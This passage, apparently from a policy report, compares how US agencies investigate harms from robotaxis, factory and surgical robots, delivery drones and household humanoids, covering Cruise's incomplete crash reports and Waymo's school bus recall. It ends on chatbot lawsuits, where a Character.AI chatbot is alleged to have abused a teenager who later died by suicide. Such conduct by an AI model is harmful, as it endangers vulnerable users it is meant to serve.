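Crash counts can mislead unless they are adjusted for miles driven. If one robotaxi company reports 200 crashes in a year over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million miles, the first has 4 crashes per million miles and the second has 10. The second company's crash rate is two and a half times as high, even though it reported a tenth as many crashes. Even this comparison could mislead if one fleet drove mostly on quiet suburban roads and the other in a crowded city center. For Level 2 cars, the useful figure would be miles driven with the system switched on, which is even harder to obtain.

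Crash counts also depend on how much each company knows about its vehicles' crashes. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and usually learns of a collision at once. A carmaker whose customers own the cars may hear about one only if somebody complains, and the complaint may not mention that driver assistance was on. A carmaker that receives detailed data from its vehicles can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often. NHTSA warns readers of this and tells them not to assume the data are statistically representative.

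Comparisons over time are risky too. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could result from the $1,000 threshold and the other new exclusions. Some companies also misclassified crashes in earlier years, reporting Level 2 systems as automated driving systems or the reverse.

NHTSA says it designed the order as an early warning of defects, not as a scorecard, and that it can demand mileage once it opens an investigation. This defense is reasonable for the agency's own purposes, because five similar crashes at highway exits may justify an inquiry no matter how many miles the cars drove. But the public, city officials and researchers cannot demand mileage, so they have only the raw crash counts.

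### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The order depends on companies reporting their own crashes truthfully. Its most serious test came in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

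Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The 2023 version of the order, then in force, required the company to report the crash within one day and update its report on the tenth day. Both the first report and the update described the collision but left out the dragging.

Cruise also met officials on October 3 and showed them video of the crash, but its staff did not mention the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, later said that the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded in January 2024 that the company had tried to play the full video but that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile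 attitude toward regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators.

The authorities responded over the next 13 months:

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling them unsafe and saying that the company had misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | NHTSA | Received Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision |
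| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services | Penalty of $112,500 for withholding information |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, with at least two years of closer supervision |
| November 14, 2024 | US Department of Justice | Criminal fine of $500,000 after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation; prosecution deferred for three years |

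The three fines came to about $2.1 million, which was not much for a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA's share was about 1 percent of the order's maximum at the time, $131.6 million, but the agency was less lenient than that percentage suggests. The penalty builds up by the day, and a company could reach the maximum only by committing many violations or leaving them uncorrected for years. At $26,315 a day, one false report left uncorrected for 30 days could cost a company at most about $790,000. Two could cost about $1.6 million, close to what Cruise paid NHTSA.

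Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. The DMV suspended them 22 days after the crash, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. NHTSA could not have taken the same step as the DMV because it does not issue such permits.

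NHTSA later extended the reporting deadline from one day to five, partly by arguing that companies tend to contact it on their own after a notable crash. Cruise did speak to the agency within a day, but it left out the worst fact. NHTSA based its penalty on the written reports. The case is a strong reason to keep written reports compulsory but a weak one for restoring the one-day deadline, since Cruise's account was still incomplete after ten days.

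## Waymo and school buses: a recall and two investigations without a crash

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator aboard passed a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped to let students off. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left side, and a second arm at the front kept children from walking too close to the bumper. The robotaxi came out of a side street to the right of the bus, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students who were getting off, and away down the other side. It hit nobody, so the Standing General Order, which covers only crashes, did not require Waymo to report the incident.

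The Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of the maneuver, according to Michigan Public (2025), and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes, and gives "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation. NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

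### Nineteen violations in Austin

The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to review video from its buses, whose cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. Under a city ordinance, violation notices go to a vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo received them, as Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains.

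On November 5, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had occurred since then. In one, the robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

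The district concluded that the updates were not working. The five violations don't quite prove that, because Waymo installed its fix in stages between November 5 and November 17 and all five happened by November 14, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. But Waymo had given the district the impression that the problem was over, and nobody could tell from a video which cars had the update.

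### How the recall worked

On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at the hours the district named, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo decided to file one. It called the recall voluntary, which was legally correct, but the timing suggests that the email influenced its decision.

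The company is the first to decide whether there is a defect. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers identified the behavior in October while analyzing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with their stop arms out. On October 30, an internal Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release and began studying how much risk the behavior posed. On December 2, the company's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall, which Waymo filed on December 10.

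A recall filing identifies the product, the number of vehicles, the defect and the danger it creates. It also explains how the company decided on the recall and what it will do about the problem. In Waymo's recall, the product was software, specifically the versions from the August 20, 2025 release up to but not including the November 5 release. Waymo had installed them on 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The defect appeared when the August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The fix made cars prioritize staying stopped over clearing the road whenever a school bus had its lights flashing or its stop arm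 out.

The recall was technically an ordinary software update, which a chatbot developer can send out or withdraw without telling any regulator. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no customers to notify, and it had finished installing the update more than three weeks before it filed. The filing mattered because it publicly recorded which versions had the defect, what caused it, and when Waymo said it had fixed them. NHTSA could then hold the company to that date. Waymo has also filed a recall with only a temporary fix in place. That recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

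NHTSA's first response to a recall filing is mostly clerical. Its letter about an earlier Waymo recall, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, acknowledged the filing, gave it a number and asked the company to check the details before publication. The agency has to investigate to find out whether a fix works.

It had already started. On December 3, a week before the filing, NHTSA sent Waymo twelve numbered requests with a deadline of January 20, 2026. Late or incomplete answers could bring the same daily fines as a missing crash report. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded, among other things:

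- how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- video of every incident, with a matching display of the car's planned path and the software's predictions about nearby road users
- an explanation of the software's decision in each case
- all related tests, analyses and simulations, including drafts
- every relevant design change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days

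NHTSA could use the first of these figures to calculate how often a Waymo fails when it meets a school bus. Waymo could ask the agency to keep business secrets in its answers confidential.

### Violations after the fix

More violations followed. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, described a December 1 video of a Waymo passing a bus while students were boarding, after the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations came after the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total had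 reached 24 violations. Another Waymo passed a bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

Waymo's filing already gave reason to think that the defect was only part of the problem. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on November 14, but by that date Austin alone had filmed 19 violations. At least seven of those violations therefore either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the defect.

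NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which it opened on November 6. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported that the query covers almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is checking the fix and investigating what caused the incidents that came after it. The query could lead to a demand for a new or broader recall, though it is not a finding that the fix failed.

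Both statements could be true. The defective software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterward. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, most could have come after the fix even if the fix halved the rate, though the remaining violations would still be a safety problem. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because the months since March include the summer vacation and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. NHTSA could clear up much of this by publishing the number of incidents and their dates, but it has kept the total confidential.

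### The question sent to Michigan

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. On March 3 it published preliminary findings about one of the violations under the title *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

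The Waymo contacted remote assistance, whose workers give driverless cars information or advice but do not drive them. A worker in Novi, Michigan, received the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the Waymo's side of the street before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anybody.

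The December recall dealt with cars that moved off to clear the road for a bus, but this car moved off after a worker gave it a wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not prevent that, so an investigation has to cover the worker, their equipment and the company's procedures as well as the car.

Investigators should look beyond the worker's mistake. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far in its headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A careless worker needs better training or supervision, but training won't help a careful worker whose video is blurred or delayed. The worker may also have had too little time or too many cars to handle, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's signals were off. Investigators should also examine the design of the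 software, which let a single "No" send the car past a bus it had stopped for. The NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash likewise went beyond an operator's mistake to examine why the company relied on that operator.

NHTSA had also thought about the people involved. Its December questions defined the system under investigation to include equipment "on or off the vehicle". It asked what part remote workers played in deciding whether a car could pass a bus, and how Waymo designed the interface they used. A defect investigation can therefore reach beyond the car. But the two agencies need the answers for different purposes:

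| | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2025, after a television report | January 2026, after more than 20 violations in Austin |
| Main question | Is there a safety defect, and did the recall fix it? | What caused the violations, and what would prevent more? |
| Waymo's role | Must answer the agency's questions or face fines | A party to the investigation, alongside the school district |
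| Timetable | Recall filed within eight weeks; recall query opened after almost 13 months | Preliminary findings in March 2026; at the board's usual pace, a final report in 2027 or early 2028 |
| Possible result | Another recall, by order if necessary | Recommendations that nobody has to follow |

NHTSA got a remedy on the record faster, but the NTSB explained events to the public better. Within two months, the public learned what the worker in Michigan had answered. This time the board also had the district as a useful second party. The district cannot examine Waymo's software, but its cameras recorded what the cars did, so the investigators do not have to rely on Waymo for that information.

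### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main defense is that nobody was hurt. When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, Claims Journal reported. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The company also says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, a figure it repeated in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

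If that figure is right, it supports a serious argument against the pause the district wanted. The pause would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours a day, and some of their passengers would have traveled instead in cars more likely to injure a pedestrian.

The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that the illegal passes were safe. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, 24 passes would still end without a collision about 98 percent of the time, but few parents would accept that risk. The pedestrian figure also covers all of Waymo's driving, so a car could do well on it and still be bad at stopping for school buses.

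The critic Phil Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

That is hard to check without knowing how much of the traffic that met those buses was Waymo's. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3 percent of the total. If Waymo's cars made up 0.03 percent of that traffic, their violation rate was about ten times the average, but if they made up 1 percent, it was less than a third of the average. Waymo should be able to supply its own count of encounters, since NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped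 bus.

Koopman's other objections do not depend on the estimate. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking tools to keep the cars away from buses. It apparently did neither. A human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license, but Koopman could find no consequence for Waymo from state regulators. The tickets were $300 each, so even 24 would have cost Waymo only $7,200. Koopman suggests a points system for driverless cars that would force a company to stop operating in the relevant conditions after repeated violations.

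He also argues that if the failures were new in the fall of 2025, Waymo's earlier miles are weak evidence about them, because the cars drove those miles on different software. In its recall filing, Waymo traced the defect to the August release, which supports his premise. One bad release does not invalidate the company's whole record, but it does mean that 100 million safe miles do not guarantee that the next update will be safe.

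### Why a near miss got this much attention

NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash based on Waymo's own mandatory report, but it learned of the school bus cases from outsiders. Someone filmed the first case in Atlanta, and a television station broadcast the video. Austin's school district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, supplied the rest. Atlanta's schools recorded only six violations. Koopman thinks most of the reports came from Austin because it had the cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching.

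The law also made the evidence easy to interpret. In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus showing its signals and remain stopped, so a video can establish a violation even if no child was nearby. In Santa Monica, by contrast, NHTSA has to judge whether 17 mph was cautious enough near a school, and reasonable engineers could disagree.

The NTSB can investigate without a death or a crash, and Koopman thinks its earlier recommendations about school buses may have influenced its decision to investigate Waymo. His best argument for an inquiry is that a public report lets other developers learn lessons that Waymo might otherwise keep to itself.

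Waymo had its own evidence from the beginning. The first event in its recall filing also dates from September 22 and may be the Atlanta incident. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo says it found the event through its own monitoring, but NHTSA learned of the problem from the news.

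## Robots in factories, hospitals, homes and the air

Industrial robots, surgical robots, delivery drones and household robots come under different federal rules, which lead investigators to ask different questions. Waymo's cars drew two federal investigations over school buses without touching anyone. The fact that a car is heavy and can kill people may help explain this, but it isn't a sufficient explanation, because other machines with bodies are treated differently.

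### A factory robot in Alabama

On June 18, 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, 20, and three co-workers went into a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her two weeks before her wedding, according to the federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2016).

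An employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours, under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. Both deadlines are much shorter than the five days a robotaxi company has to report a death. But the duty falls on the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, and it also covers accidents that don't involve robots, such as a fall from a ladder.

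OSHA announced its citations in mid-December, just within the six-month legal limit. It listed 23 violations, 19 of them willful, with each instance counted separately, though a later OSHA release gives a total of 51. The central issue was lockout, which requires workers to cut a dangerous machine's power and lock the switch before anyone enters, so that the machine cannot restart.

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it applies the rules that cover other machines. In July 2025 a worker in Florida died after entering the unprotected area of a machine that stacks concrete blocks. OSHA's *US Department of Labor cites Miami-based concrete product manufacturer* (2026) lists familiar failures of guarding and lockout, with penalties of $58,604. After another worker died while cleaning a machine at a vegetable plant, the agency again cited lockout failures but proposed a fine of more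 than $1 million. *US Department of Labor proposes more than $1M fine following worker fatality* describes those violations as willful and repeated, whereas the ones at the concrete plant were classed as "serious", a lower category. The size of the penalty reflected the employer's conduct and apparently not the machine's sophistication.

Lockout also lets OSHA largely ignore software, because once the power is off, it doesn't matter what the control program would have done next. This is a sensible way to protect people from a robot bolted to the floor, since one precaution works against many different faults. But it doesn't explain why the robot restarted, which other factories with the same equipment might want to know. OSHA cannot make a manufacturer recall a robot.

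The agency can make an employer pay, but it can take years. In February 2023, an administrative law judge upheld most of the Ajin violations, and the company agreed to pay more than $1.3 million. That was more than six and a half years after Elsea's death, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. In a separate criminal case, Ajin pleaded guilty and received probation, a compulsory safety plan and $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*.

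### How many workers robots injure

Few deaths like Elsea's are recorded. For *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a federal census of workplace deaths for robot-related keywords and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of them. In 78 percent of the deaths, the robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. A keyword search misses any death whose description calls the robot a "machine" or a "press", so 41 is a minimum.

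Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. These accidents injured 93 people. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, in which many people lost fingers, and mobile robots caused the other 23, in which many people broke legs or feet.

These figures are too low as well. The reports leave out most private employers in states that run their own workplace safety programs, including California. After the reporting rule's first year, OSHA estimated that employers might be failing to report half or more of the severe injuries they should. Because most reports describe the accident in a few sentences, researchers can usually tell which part of the body the robot hit but not whether its software had a fault.

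### A surgical robot in Washington state

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. A surgeon operates the best-known one, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, from a console, using hand controls to move the instruments. The machine makes few decisions, so when an operation goes wrong, the cause may be a broken instrument, a software error or a mistake by the surgeon.

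In September 2008 a surgeon in Bremerton, Washington, used a da Vinci surgical robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first robotic operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Taylor suffered serious complications and died about four years later. His widow sued the manufacturer, Intuitive, arguing that its warnings were inadequate. A jury found for the company, but in 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

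The details of the surgeon's training came out in the lawsuit. The FDA's reporting rules concern the device. The agency does not regulate how doctors practice medicine, and hospitals decide when a surgeon is ready to operate with a robot.

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if the patient was unharmed. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

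The manufacturer also has to investigate each event. The FDA reviews a surgical robot's software before the robot goes on sale, and it can later inspect the company and order a recall. It does not routinely send its own staff to investigate what happened in an operating room. The agency publishes the reports in an online database without patients' names.

Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues (2016) used that database for *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013:

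| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other | 1,028 | 9.7% |

The malfunctions included electrical arcing, instruments that moved unexpectedly, and burnt or broken pieces that fell into patients. Three-quarters of the reports concerned the sort of warning sign that NHTSA has declined to collect for cars. Using estimates of how many operations surgeons had performed, the researchers put deaths and injuries at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures, a rate that had been fairly stable since 2007.

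A stable rate of reports does not prove a stable rate of harm. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the death, and many reports contain too little detail to tell whether it did. Cooper, Ibrahim, Lyu and colleagues (2015), in *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, compared news stories and court records with the FDA's database and found eight cases that companies had not reported properly. Their method could find only cases that had already been in the news or in court, so it cannot show how many others are missing.

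### Amazon's drones and a crane

On October 1, 2025, an Amazon delivery drone hit a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane's operator stopped work to look into it, and a second drone then flew into the crane. Nobody was hurt. FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reported that the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, both opened investigations.

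The board's factual findings, copied in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), suggest a gap in Amazon's procedures. Its ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. At about 6:58 that morning, they saw no obstructions. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The operator estimated that it reached about 197 feet, and the first drone's planned route was at about 200 feet. The crews would not have checked for new obstacles again for about four hours.

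Investigators downloaded the drone's flight data and traced its path to within about 150 feet of the crane. The findings do not explain why the drone failed to avoid a large object directly ahead, or why the second drone could fly into the same crane after the first crashed. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same crane within minutes suggested a systemic problem. That seems right. A better rooftop scan would have helped, but so would a system that grounded the other drones when one disappeared.

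The board has examined Amazon's software more directly. In December 2024, at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 drone, the same model, cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, reported that faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register that the drones had landed. It also reported that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, and that the previous model had a backup sensor. Amazon disputes the point about the backup sensor, and FLYING notes that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. But the board's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an improper altitude indication "from a recent software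 update", which led to a loss of engine power.

These investigations are small compared with the Tempe inquiry. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), on another crash at Pendleton two months later, is five pages long and draws on Amazon's account. That crash happened during a test in which staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown a second drone overhead to see how the MK30 would respond. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reported that the board ranked the crane collision as a Class 3 investigation, well below a major one.

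### When a drone crash is an "accident"

The NTSB had a duty to investigate the crashes on the test range but not the collision with the crane. Under the rules in the eCFR, an operator must notify the board immediately of an accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure. An event involving an unmanned aircraft counts as an "accident" if somebody dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged and holds an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's approval of it as safe to fly.

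The NTSB adopted this definition in its *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022). Previously, damage alone qualified as an accident only if the drone weighed 300 pounds or more, which excluded the small delivery drones then starting to fly over towns. The board first proposed to cover any drone with an airworthiness "certificate or approval". Commenters pointed out that "approval" might include a broad range of exemptions that the FAA grants case by case under a 2018 law, and the board dropped the word. It expected certificates to become more common as the industry grew.

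The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* confirms that Amazon's deliveries use one of those exemptions. PaxEx.Aero's *Amazon Prime Air drones secure FAA exemption* quotes the agency's explanation that the exemption for an earlier model allowed deliveries without an airworthiness certificate. Experimental test drones do hold certificates. Manufacturers wanted the board to exclude these drones because they fly in remote places, but the board kept them in so that it could find problems before commercial use. That is a good reason to investigate test crashes, but it doesn't justify treating a crash over a city as less important.

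The board can still choose to investigate, as it did in Tolleson, or decline. On November 18, 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, damaging its propellers. According to FLYING, Amazon reported the event and the FAA investigated, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

Many other commercial drones fall under a separate rule, eCFR's *Safety event reporting*, which gives the pilot of a small drone ten days to tell the FAA about a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The FAA (2024) expected only about 41 operators a year to file such reports. Amazon's delivery drones fly under the rules for air carriers instead.

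A rule the FAA proposed in 2025, known as Part 108, may make the gap permanent. It covers drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The agency would accept manufacturers' declarations that their drones meet its standards instead of issuing traditional airworthiness certificates. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026. If it keeps that approach, most delivery drone crashes will stay outside the board's definition of an accident unless somebody is badly hurt.

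### Humanoid robots at home

A household robot is a consumer product, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates it. A company must notify the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the case is unclear, the company may first investigate for up to ten working days. The duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt, but the company makes the initial judgment about whether a report is required. The commission generally keeps these reports confidential unless they lead to a recall or other public action.

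The commission depends heavily on the information companies send it. Its 2026 budget request covered 459 full-time staff to oversee thousands of types of product, down from about 545 staff in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

No American agency appears to have publicly investigated an injury from a humanoid robot run by a general AI model. The best-known allegation of a dangerous failure came from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, filed against the company in November 2025 over his dismissal. Figure's humanoids run on a model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. Gruendel alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator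 door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

Even if the story about the refrigerator is true, Figure probably had no duty to report it. OSHA's deadlines apply only when a worker dies or suffers one of the listed injuries. The commission's rules cover products distributed to consumers, and Figure was still developing the robot. The public learned of the alleged near miss through a lawsuit against the developer, which is also how it usually learns of a chatbot's failures.

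The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against any consumer product that threatens to injure people, but manufacturers have little guidance in advance on what makes a humanoid robot safe. A product-liability lawyer writing for Mondaq overstates the gap slightly in arguing that no coherent federal framework governs humanoids in homes, because regulators wrote the existing rules with robot vacuum cleaners and factory arms in mind. Precautions that work in factories do not transfer easily to humanoids. Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone nearby. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

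Remote workers also complicate investigations. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO household robot in October 2025, it said its staff could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. After an injury, an investigator would need to know whether the model or a person had been in control, as the NTSB did with the Waymo that passed a school bus on a remote worker's advice. The commission's reporting rule does not require companies to keep records of who was in control.

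The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not have authority over everything a robot does just because the robot has a body. In *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman told toy makers that the commission could act on AI toys that create unreasonable risks of physical injury, and that it had so far found no evidence of such injuries. The commission could clearly act on a toy robot whose arm traps a child's finger, but it is much less clear that it could do anything if the same toy frightens the child or encourages her to keep secrets from her parents.

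### The robot or the setting?

The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Factory robot | Surgical robot | Delivery drone | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | Death, serious injury or certain serious incidents; substantial damage if the drone is certified | Information suggesting a dangerous defect |
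| Deadline | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours otherwise | Usually 30 days for the manufacturer, 10 working days for the hospital | Immediately | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of inquiry |
| Who investigates | OSHA | The manufacturer, under FDA oversight | NTSB and FAA | The manufacturer and the CPSC |
| Is the record public? | Yes: citations and brief injury reports | Yes: reports without patients' names | Yes, if the NTSB investigates | Mostly only after a recall |
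| Is software examined? | Seldom; the focus is on guarding, lockout and training | Before sale, and by the manufacturer after a malfunction | Yes, in the Pendleton crashes | It can be, but no humanoid case has tested this |

Amazon's drones provide something close to a controlled comparison, although four incidents cannot prove a general rule. The NTSB had to investigate when one drone fell on a test range in Pendleton, but it could have ignored two of the same model that crashed in a commercial district in Tolleson, because their paperwork was different. The factory cases also suggest that the type of machine matters little to how an accident is investigated, since OSHA treated a robot, a block-stacking machine and a vegetable processor in much the same way.

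All these agencies get their authority from the possibility of physical harm, and none of them could have applied the same rules to a program that only produced text. Severity also matters, which is presumably why the board investigated the crane collision and not the broken cable. But once a machine can injure someone, the setting largely determines who has to report, who investigates and whether anyone examines the software.

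A humanoid robot could move between these systems without any change to its design or software. If it drops a heavy box on a warehouse worker and the worker is admitted to a hospital, the employer has 24 hours to tell OSHA, which will probably ask how the employer kept people at a safe distance. If it drops the box on its owner at home, the manufacturer first has to decide whether it has learned of a reportable defect, and the public may never see what it tells the commission.

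## Chatbot harms: lawsuits, inquiries and a withdrawn update

When a family blames a chatbot for a death, none of the agencies that investigate accidents involving cars, drones and factory robots investigates it, and the family's main way to find out what happened is to sue. The two best-known American suits, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, both concern teenagers who died by suicide.

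### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* lists the defendants as the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to Insurance Journal, Garcia alleged that the chatbot had subjected her son to prolonged abuse, some of it sexual, and that the company gave its characters human mannerisms to hook children. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output.

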